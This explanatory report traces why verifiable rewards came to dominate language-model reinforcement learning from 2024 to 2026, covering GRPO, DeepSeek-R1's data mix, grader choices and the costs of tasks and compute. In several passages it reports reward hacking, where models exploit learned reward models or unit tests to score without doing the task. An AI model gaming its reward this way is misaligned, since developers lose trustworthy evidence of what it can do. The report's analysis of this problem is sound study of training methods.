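# Why verifiable rewards dominated language-model reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

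## What a verifiable reward is and how a model is trained on it

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

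Between 2024 and 2026, developers switched to getting the reward for most of their new reinforcement learning from a program that checks an output against a known answer, a test or a rule. This kind of reward is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of tasks, given as prompts, such as a mathematics problem or a request for a short program. The model makes several attempts at every task. An attempt, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one complete try from prompt to final output. Software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so attempts at the same task differ and some may succeed where others fail. The attempts at one task in one step form a group.

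A grader then scores each attempt. The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters slightly, so as to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. The next step begins with the updated model. The main practical difference from fine-tuning on examples is that nobody has to supply worked solutions, only prompts and a way to score the attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the size of one such run. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million graded attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. The run went through its question set only 1.6 times, but other runs repeat questions far more. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions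 hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

### Two sources for the score

The older source of reward is a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on a large collection of these choices and use its output as the score when training the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

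The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues explain that developers accept this indirect procedure because politeness, tone or harmlessness has no single correct answer to compare with, and because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

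RLVR keeps RLHF's training loop but replaces the grader with a program, called a checker or verifier. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as a fixed positive number if the program finds the output correct and zero otherwise. The rest of its training objective is the same as in RLHF, including a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version.

For mathematics, the checker is often an answer matcher. Lambert gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model can reason at any length but must put its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the correct one, 77. If they match, the reward is 1. The program doesn't check the working, so a muddled derivation that ends in 77 gets the same reward as a clean one.

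For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's solution on chosen inputs. If the task is to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the tests might require that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. Usually, a solution that passes every test earns a reward of 1 and any other solution earns 0, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. The checker doesn't compare the solution with a reference answer, so it accepts any of the thousands of different programs that would pass. Lambert recalls that his team dropped its first name for the method, "RL with Ground Truth rewards", because a test or a rule can verify an output even when nobody has written down a single correct answer.

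Rules can check the form of a response in the same way. The Tülu 3 team rewarded responses that met explicit constraints in the instructions, using a separate function to check each type of constraint. DeepSeek added a reward for placing the reasoning between the designated tags.

Training on verifiable rewards depends on finding tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a person a long time to solve but can be checked almost at once. Much of mathematics and programming has this property, but a good deal of other work does not.

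### From scores to updates

A raw score of 1 is hard to use alone, because the algorithm needs to know whether the attempt did better or worse than this model usually does on this task. The standard algorithm of the RLHF years, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), handles that with yet another neural network, the critic, which learns to predict the expected score. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed doing without it. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes the average of the group as the expected score. The result for each attempt is its advantage:

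A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rewards in its group.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above the mean and a failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two passes together have as much weight in the update as the six failures, with the opposite sign.

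If 6 of the 8 had passed, the magnitudes would swap, to +0.58 for a pass and −1.73 for a failure. The formula therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a routine one. The scale of the reward doesn't matter. Tülu 3 gave 10 points for a correct answer where others give 1, but the advantages under this formula would be identical. When every attempt in a group fails, or every one passes, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

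The algorithm then applies the attempt's advantage to every token in it. Tokens in a passing attempt become somewhat more likely in their context, and tokens in a failing attempt somewhat less. This is crude, because a correct solution that spends two pages on a wrong approach before recovering gets credit for those pages too. The method relies on averaging over many attempts, so that steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more likely and the effects on other steps roughly cancel. The algorithm also caps how much any token's probability can count towards one update, which keeps each update small.

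GRPO and RLVR are separate choices, though they often appear together. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO on scores from a learned reward model, while the Tülu 3 team used a checker with PPO and a critic.

### From mathematics problems to coding agents

Researchers rewarded models for correct answers before the term "verifiable reward" came into use. Lambert traces the practice through STaR and TRICE, which used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning in 2022 and 2023, and through VinePPO, which trained on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone. Other groups used the results of running code or of checks by theorem-proving software. According to Lambert, these methods either did not scale as well as later ones or improved mathematical skill while reducing general ability.

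In *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), Shao and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. It was still unclear whether exact checkers worked better than reward models. In one comparison, GRPO with a reward model beat a simpler method that reinforced only the attempts a rule had marked correct. But the simpler method also didn't penalise wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show which source of scores was better.

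OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The company shared little more. *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities* reports that Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's research lead, said the optimisation algorithm and the training dataset were both new, but it describes the company as vague about the details. Most histories still begin the RLVR era with o1 because of what other developers did next.

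The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, released *Tülu 3*, an openly documented family of models. Lambert and colleagues presented RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods. Their contribution was to use it as the last stage in training a general assistant, after fine-tuning and preference training, on roughly 30,000 prompts. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

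In January 2025, DeepSeek reported much larger gains. To train a model called R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it first, and rewarded only correct answers and correct format. During training, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's attempts also grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work without any examples of how to do so. DeepSeek released the models and described the method in detail, so other developers could copy it.

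Simon Willison's review of the year, *2025* (2025), found that every notable AI laboratory had released at least one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The training tasks were also changing. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert dates the turn towards agents, models that use tools over many steps, to open models such as GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and DeepSeek V3.2 that December. By April 2026 developers were competing on how well their new models did long coding jobs. In such a job, a model may read files, run commands and edit a repository before unit tests determine the reward. Developers used the same method for office software, where a program can open the finished spreadsheet and compare its cells with the expected values.

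### What "dominated" means

RLVR dominated in the sense that it took the largest share of new reinforcement-learning compute and of the effort spent building new tasks, though it did not replace every other method. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the broadest version of the claim in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025. He described fine-tuning and RLHF as short stages that used little compute, whereas RLVR runs could go on much longer and "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". This is a well-placed observer's judgement rather than a measured share, but it fits the sequence of releases.

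RLHF was still used to train qualities that no checker can verify, mainly tone, helpfulness and safety. Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through large amounts of it. The final DeepSeek-R1 was trained with two reward models, one for helpfulness, fitted to 66,000 pairs of responses, and one for safety, fitted to 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. An earlier DeepSeek model compared the responses in the helpfulness pairs, a job people do in classic RLHF. The second reinforcement-learning stage used preference scores only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

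RLHF and RLVR have also become less distinct than their definitions suggest. Lambert tells his students that a sharp contrast between them is mostly a teaching device, because current runs mix checkers with reward models and with rubric grading, in which graders score an output against a written list of criteria. Claims about "most" reinforcement learning therefore describe this mix of methods.

### Three explanations

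People in the field usually give three reasons why mathematics and code made up so much of the mix, and each could turn out to be wrong.

Once someone has written the answer key or the tests, a computer can grade five million attempts without anyone being paid to judge them. This saves a large share of the total cost only if grading would otherwise have been a large part of it, because someone still has to build the tasks and the model still has to generate every attempt on expensive hardware.

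Exact checks are also supposed to resist reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A reward model is an approximation, and a model trained against it for a long time tends to exploit the places where the approximation is poor. Karpathy calls the reward functions of RLVR "non-gameable". This claim is stronger than necessary, because exact checks would still have an advantage if they failed later, or less badly, than learned graders.

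The remaining reason is that mathematics problems and small coding tasks are quick to finish and easy to repeat. Developers can reset them to the same starting state and run many attempts in parallel. A sales campaign or a clinical trial takes months, and developers cannot restart it from the same point to test a different approach. If speed and repeatability are the main reasons developers keep to mathematics and code, an inexpensive grader for sales campaigns that the model could not game would change very little, because the model would still wait months for its first score.

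## What developers said and what their published recipes show

Developers explained the move to verifiable rewards mainly by the quality of the score. They mentioned cost less often, and rarely meant the wages of human graders. Hardly any mentioned the speed of the tasks, although it shaped at least one well-documented recipe.

### The reasons they gave

Reward models drew criticism before verifiable rewards had succeeded. In August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, Karpathy called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check", in a post that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He argued that its scores were only a stand-in for solving the problem, and that models learned to exploit them so quickly that developers could not run RLHF for long. In a game, by contrast, winning is an unambiguous reward. He thought nobody had yet convincingly shown that reinforcement learning with that kind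 of reward worked at scale on a language model in an open domain.

Karpathy listed some tasks that seemed to have no objective reward: summarising an article, answering a vague question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. The last example looks odd now, since a developer can often run equivalent tests on both versions of a program. The post's date matters more than its examples, because it came before o1 and so Karpathy cannot have made up this reason to explain o1's success. Most of the other statements came from people who already had good results to explain.

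That November, Lambert and colleagues had the narrower aim of improving skills that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and following precise instructions. The scores of their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, show why they might have wanted an extra stage for this. Preference training had lowered its accuracy on MATH from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%. RLVR also added one point on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The RLVR data had no coding set, and the model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 97.2% to 95.9%.

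DeepSeek avoided using neural reward models for reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had seen that these models were susceptible to it in large-scale training. The paper adds that reward models have to be retrained repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute and complicates the rest of the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes what seems to be an earlier and slightly weaker wording, in which DeepSeek found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking".

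DeepSeek's concern was therefore compute and engineering. Later summaries tend to emphasize a different saving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents RLVR as an improvement on RLHF because it doesn't need human feedback. This saves money for a developer who pays people to compare responses, but DeepSeek was already using one of its own models for the helpfulness comparisons.

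DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. It dropped them because it found the steps hard to define and judge, and because it expected the model to hack any learned grader of steps. The company cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. Developers seldom publish such failures, so most recipes don't show whether the developer tested a learned grader and rejected it or never tried one.

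In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that people are "actually quite bad judges of what a better answer is" and have biases, including one about length. If he is right, training with a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would still reinforce some of the wrong things. Douglas thought RLHF had brought outputs closer to what people wanted without necessarily making models better at difficult problems. He preferred signals of whether an output was correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a set of unit tests, though he added that models hack tests too.

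Douglas used the same idea to explain why models had improved faster at software than at essays. He guessed that AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that people can verify.

He also described a trade-off. A developer can pay people to break a skill into smaller steps and reward each one, or it can use more compute on attempts and reward only the end result. He said he couldn't really talk about how developers currently strike that balance. OpenAI had been similarly vague about o1. Closed developers usually make such statements without publishing the recipes that would let an outsider check them.

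In December 2025, Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RLVR offered "high capability/$", meaning a large gain in ability for each dollar spent on training. He attributed the gain to longer training on a reward he considered hard to game, not to the cost of grading. Raschka wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that a deterministic label of right or wrong was enough for a model to learn complex problem-solving. If both are right, much of the economic advantage depends on the quality of the reward and would shrink if checkers became easy to hack.

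### What DeepSeek trained R1 on

*DeepSeek-R1* remains unusually useful because DeepSeek published both its reasons and its data mix. The final model's reinforcement learning drew on these prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems | A program matches the answer with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Competition problems and bug fixes | Test cases |
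| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions | A program matches the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles and brain-teasers | An automatic check of the answer |
| General | 66,000 | Writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | Learned reward models for helpfulness and safety |

By this count, checkers graded 80,000 of 146,000 prompts, or 55%. The company also describes 8,000 bug fixes and 12,000 safety prompts that the table seems to leave out. Including them lowers the share to 53%.

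Prompt counts understate the importance of the checkers. DeepSeek used only rules in the first reinforcement-learning stage. In the second, it used preference scores only for the last 400 steps, and it kept training on reasoning prompts during those steps. It kept that period short because more training on preference scores might lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, offers another explanation, that the model's reasoning skills were fragile at first and could survive preference rewards only after earlier stages had strengthened them. DeepSeek's explanation is simpler and also accounts for why the company stopped after 400 steps.

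The second stage changed the model a great deal, even though it used reward models only briefly. Scores rose on two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses to user requests, from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard. Some of the ArenaHard gain may reflect similarity between the training and the test, since DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

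DeepSeek's published evidence for its main reason is also limited. In the one run it shows, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. DeepSeek had trained the reward model that produced this score only on questions that did not require reasoning. The run is good evidence against using a helpfulness score to train a model to program, but it doesn't show whether a reward model built to judge mathematical correctness would also have failed.

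DeepSeek's recipe shows how the choice of grader narrowed the choice of tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness difficult to determine, and it used only multiple-choice questions for science. Both decisions made exact checking possible but excluded much of what mathematicians and scientists do.

Software engineering differs because unit tests for it already existed. DeepSeek still did little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks because, it said, long evaluation times slowed the training. As a result, R1 showed no great improvement on software-engineering benchmarks over DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same pretrained network. This is the clearest support for the third explanation in any of these documents, since the tasks could be checked automatically and the obstacle was the time the checks took.

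DeepSeek also accepted graders that were not programs. It reported that rules had resisted hacking well, and so had language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. These models worked best for answers of a phrase or a single sentence. DeepSeek used them to select some of the fine-tuning examples for R1, where rules alone could not cover the questions. The company seems to have cared most about whether the grader had a correct answer to compare against.

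Rules could also reward matters of taste, such as readability. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. It accepted slightly worse performance to make the text easier for people to read.

### The graders in 2026 recipes

Developers who published recipes in 2026 used a wider range of graders, including in subjects where R1 had relied on programs. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, but a model to verify answers in science and mathematics. In a comparison on an internal model over 450 training steps, the model-based verifier led to results 2.0% better on average than math-verify, a program that compares mathematical answers. StepFun therefore replaced an exact check with a learned one because the learned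 one worked better, the opposite of what DeepSeek's warning would suggest. The two companies' experiences may differ because a verifier that only has to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form has an easier job than a reward model that has to judge overall quality.

*GLM-5* (2026), from China's Zhipu AI, describes separate training stages for reasoning, agents and general conversation. In the reasoning stage, Zhipu trained on roughly equal proportions of mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. It graded every attempt pass or fail using what it calls "judge models or evaluation systems". The agent stage relied more clearly on verifiable tasks, with over 10,000 software-engineering environments, plus terminal and search tasks.

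For general conversation, Zhipu combined three kinds of grader because each had a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what somebody can write down. Reward models that output a single score are efficient and consistent but easier to hack. Generative reward models, which write out an evaluation, are harder to hack, but their scores vary more. Zhipu also used responses by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-generated text tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

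The contrast with R1 is easiest to see by type of task:

| Task | *DeepSeek-R1* | *Step 3.5 Flash* | *GLM-5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Answer matching | Model-based verifiers | Judge models or evaluation systems |
| Code | Test cases | Rule-based checkers | Judge models or evaluation systems; verifiable environments for software engineering |
| Search by agents | Not trained | A language model scores matches with the expected entities | Verifiable environments |
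| Open-ended requests | Learned reward models | A generative reward model compares the response with a fixed reference | Rules, reward models and generative reward models |

Even when developers stopped using a program to grade attempts, they often kept pass-or-fail scores. StepFun's rubric grader for research reports could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so the company converted the three marks into two values and found that training improved faster. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a recipe for training agents, describes a router that sends each attempt to rules, a rubric grader or both, and then converts the result to 0 or 1. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model grades the attempt instead.

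DeepSeek's current position is less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain, including mathematics, code and agent tasks, with "reward models tailored to specific success criteria", then training a single model to imitate all the experts. DeepSeek had also used the term "reward model" for its rule-based checks in the R1 paper, so the phrase alone doesn't show that it has returned to learned graders.

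The share of exact checks has probably fallen in mathematics and science if only a program's check counts as exact, because StepFun uses models as graders there and Zhipu at least allows for them. There is little sign of a fall if any task with a definite right answer counts, and agent environments have added many new tasks of that kind. These descriptions don't divide training compute by grader, so the size of either change is unknown. They also come mainly from developers who release their models, and OpenAI or Anthropic may use a quite different mix.

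### Were the base models finally good enough?

These reasons all concern the reward, but the models had changed too. Researchers had rewarded correct answers since at least 2022, with modest results. Perhaps the decisive change by late 2024 was that pretrained models could solve enough hard problems to learn from their own correct solutions.

In his interview with Patel, Douglas explained that a model can learn only if it sometimes receives a reward. When a program learns a board game by playing against itself, one side always wins, so there is always something to reinforce. A language model that fails every attempt at a mathematics problem has no reward to learn from. Douglas recalled that learning curves in papers from around 2017 stayed flat for a long time while the system learned the basics. Language models largely skip that period because pretraining has already taught them a good deal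 about the tasks.

The effect is large in group-based training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of 16-attempt groups will contain a success, and the other groups contribute nothing to the update. If the model solves the problem 15% of the time, about 93% of groups will. A moderate improvement in the base model can therefore make a useless set of problems useful, with no change to the checker.

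DeepSeek's early experiments fit this account. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These small models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and more improved substantially. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the pretraining text for R1's base model contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. It believes this exposure helped the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

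In another experiment in the same paper, however, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It chose a model released in August 2024, before o1, so that the pretraining data could not include reasoning models' outputs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A large base model was evidently not a strict requirement, and at least one suitable base model existed before the boom. But R1-Zero, which started from a far larger base, reached 77.9%.

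For smaller models, learning from a stronger model also worked better than learning from rewards. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6%. A checker was available in both cases, so its availability cannot explain the gap.

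A more sceptical view is that RLVR adds little ability of its own and mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Patel raised a study from Tsinghua University in which base models, given enough attempts, could answer questions as well as the reasoning models trained from them. Douglas replied that the study had probably used far less compute for reinforcement learning than developers had spent on pretraining, but this was a guess, because he was recalling the study from memory and was unsure of its compute budget. He also pointed to Go and chess systems that had learned to play beyond human level from a clean reward.

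Better base models explain the timing well but the choice of grader much less well. A learned reward model can give different scores to two failed attempts, so it can guide even a weak model that never reaches the right answer. If a shortage of rewards had been the only obstacle, developers would have had a reason to prefer learned reward models.

Heavy pretraining on mathematics and code may partly explain why developers chose these subjects for reinforcement learning. It gave models a head start in both, regardless of how easy the answers were to check. To separate the two influences, a developer would need to train on a subject that has exact checks but rarely appears in pretraining text.

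## What grading, task building and compute cost

A developer who trains on verifiable rewards has to build each task and its checker, pay for the compute that generates the attempts, and run the checker on every attempt. Running the checker costs very little, which is usually what people mean when they call verifiable rewards cheap. But a language model that reads only the final output can also grade a long attempt for a small fraction of the attempt's cost. Mathematics and code were cheap to train on mainly because people had already written many answer keys and tests for other purposes.

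### What a task costs to buy

AI developers rarely publish what they pay for tasks. The best public figures come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at companies that sell environments, at the largest AI developers, and at newer, smaller developers.

Several estimates put the price of a task, meaning a prompt and a grader, at $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 "would be rare but possible", a price that comes up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

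The environment can cost extra. To train a model to use a website, a developer needs a copy of the site that it can reset. In an imitation Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the usual price of such a copy at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain repeat that price, so their article isn't independent evidence for it. One of their interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000.

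A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Over 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Cheap copies may be a poor bargain, since a researcher at one AI developer complained that many sellers use AI to hastily build buggy sites that are useless for training. In coding, each task more often has its own environment, because setting up a repository in a particular state is fairly cheap.

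Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A seller can copy a finished task for almost nothing, so one that agrees to exclusivity gives up sales to other developers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds that sellers have a reason to resell quickly, because a task loses value as models improve. A shared task can therefore sell for well below what it cost to build. A task that cost $2,000 would still make money if five developers paid $500 each.

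These prices are a range from a few conversations, not an average. Nobody outside the trade knows how many tasks sold for $200 and how many for $2,000, and some of the people who quoted prices sell tasks themselves. The figures also exclude tasks that developers build in-house. One founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing" recently, so market prices may cover a shrinking share of the work.

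### What the attempts cost

Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate of compute from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025). The three wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells reinforcement-learning tasks.

They began with the length of an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attempt took about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from Grok 4, xAI's model at the time, and assumed a group of 64 attempts:

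500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

That is the cost of using one task in one run. They assumed a developer would use each task five times across experiments and final training runs, for a total of $2,400.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a group size of 16 for both R1-Zero and the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, not the 64 that Erdil and colleagues attributed to the R1 training run. The 64 may have come from DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeekMath experiments, which used that group size. With 16 attempts, the estimate falls to $120 per run and $600 over five uses. Barber and Denain quote the uncorrected $2,400.

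Sixty-four attempts per task could still be realistic for some runs in 2026. Kourabi and Patel note that harder tasks generally need more attempts, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. The assumption of five uses is also uncertain. In Mechanize's 2026 discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Erdil, the company's chief technology officer, said a typical run uses a task "maybe a couple of times", because too much repetition makes the training less general. He meant a single run, so this doesn't contradict the assumption. But he also called the compute spent on any one training task "kind of small", and the 2025 argument depended on it being large.

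The price per token matters even more. Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because a developer can't sell the output of chips it is using for training. That price is right only if the developer would otherwise have sold that output. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.29 billion. At that ratio, $600 of tokens at customer prices would cost a developer about $90 to produce. A year earlier, serving costs had taken 88% of Anthropic's revenue, so the gap between customer price and production cost would have been small when Erdil and colleagues wrote. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, which supports using the customer price.

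Generating the attempts for one task could cost from $90 to $2,400, depending on these choices. Neither figure includes the compute for updating the model afterwards.

### Did task prices rise as Mechanize predicted?

Erdil and colleagues expected developers to spend on tasks in proportion to what they spend on compute, since a bad task wastes the compute used on it. They predicted that developers would pay "a few thousand dollars per task" to train their flagship models, probably within a year. Mechanize would profit if developers believed this.

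About halfway through that year, Barber and Denain's interviewees were still quoting $200 to $2,000 per task. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published that November, reports that Chinese developers were paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete record of a piece of office work. These are recordings of people at work and may come without a checker, so their prices are only a rough guide to the price of a finished task.

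In 2026, Mechanize's staff described a different market. Stephen Yang, an engineer there, said developers want cheaper training tasks in very large quantities but will pay more per task for evaluations, the private tests researchers use to compare versions of a model. Erdil agreed and said a trusted evaluation gets far more use than any single training task. The company had argued in 2025 that expensive compute justifies expensive tasks, and it now applied that reasoning to evaluations instead of training tasks.

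The forecast therefore looks wrong for the typical training task, though it may have been right for exclusive ones. Barber and Denain don't specify whether their range covers exclusive deals. If it doesn't, exclusive tasks would cost between $800 and $10,000. The same reasoning with the correct group size would have given a figure closer to the typical price, because $600 of compute would justify spending several hundred dollars on a task.

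### Who grades, and for how much

With 64 attempts and five uses, a developer needs 320 grades per task. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts, it needs 80.

| Item | Assumption | Each | 320 | 80 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit tests | 1 minute on a server at $0.20 an hour | $0.003 | $1 | $0.27 |
| Language model, final output only | 10,000 tokens read and written | $0.15 | $48 | $12 |
| Language model, whole attempt | 500,000 tokens read and written | $7.50 | $2,400 | $600 |
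| Person at the industry's average pay | 15 minutes at $31 an hour | $7.75 | $2,480 | $620 |
| Expert | 15 minutes at $111 an hour | $27.75 | $8,880 | $2,220 |
| *Generating the attempt* | 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | $2,400 | $600 |

The hourly pay figures come from *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. It gives averages of $111 at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, and $31 for AI trainers generally. A developer would pay Mercor more than $111 because Mercor adds a margin. The language model's grades are priced at the same $15 per million tokens as the attempts, which probably overstates their cost, since AI companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. The server price, the grading times and the number of tokens in a final output are illustrative assumptions.

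Group size scales every row by the same factor, so DeepSeek's smaller groups don't affect the comparison. An expert's grade costs nearly four times as much as generating the attempt, while a unit test costs less than a thousandth as much. Mercor advertises higher rates for some experts, including up to $250 an hour for doctors. At that rate, 320 grades would cost $20,000.

Human grading would have been an even larger share of the cost in early work on mathematics, because attempts were shorter. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek collected for fine-tuning R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, which would cost 9 cents to generate at Grok 4's price. One minute of human grading at $31 an hour costs 52 cents. Spending a minute on each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken almost 89,000 hours and cost about $2.75 million.

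But developers had avoided most of the expense of having people grade every attempt before they adopted verifiable rewards, because a trained reward model can grade any number of attempts. If people had spent five minutes on each of the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness model, at $31 an hour, the work would have cost about $170,000, however long the reinforcement learning lasted. Compared with RLHF, verifiable rewards therefore mainly save the cost of this data and of any later retraining of the reward model, which is much less than grading every attempt by hand would cost.

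A language-model grader that reads only the final output adds $48, or 2%, to a $2,400 compute bill. That is too little to explain why a developer would insist on unit tests. A grader that had to read the whole attempt could double the bill, which would give developers a better reason to prefer tests, though they would still be saving on compute rather than wages.

### Building the checker

Barber and Denain note that a mathematics task needs little more than a question with a checkable answer. Most such tasks don't need a software environment. Coding tasks take more work to set up, but developers could automate much of it because programmers had already written the tests.

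Kourabi and Patel illustrate this with SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks taken from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Its makers began with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and kept accepted changes that added or altered tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and software ran the tests before and after the original programmer's change. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original number, but nobody had to write a question, a solution or a test by hand.

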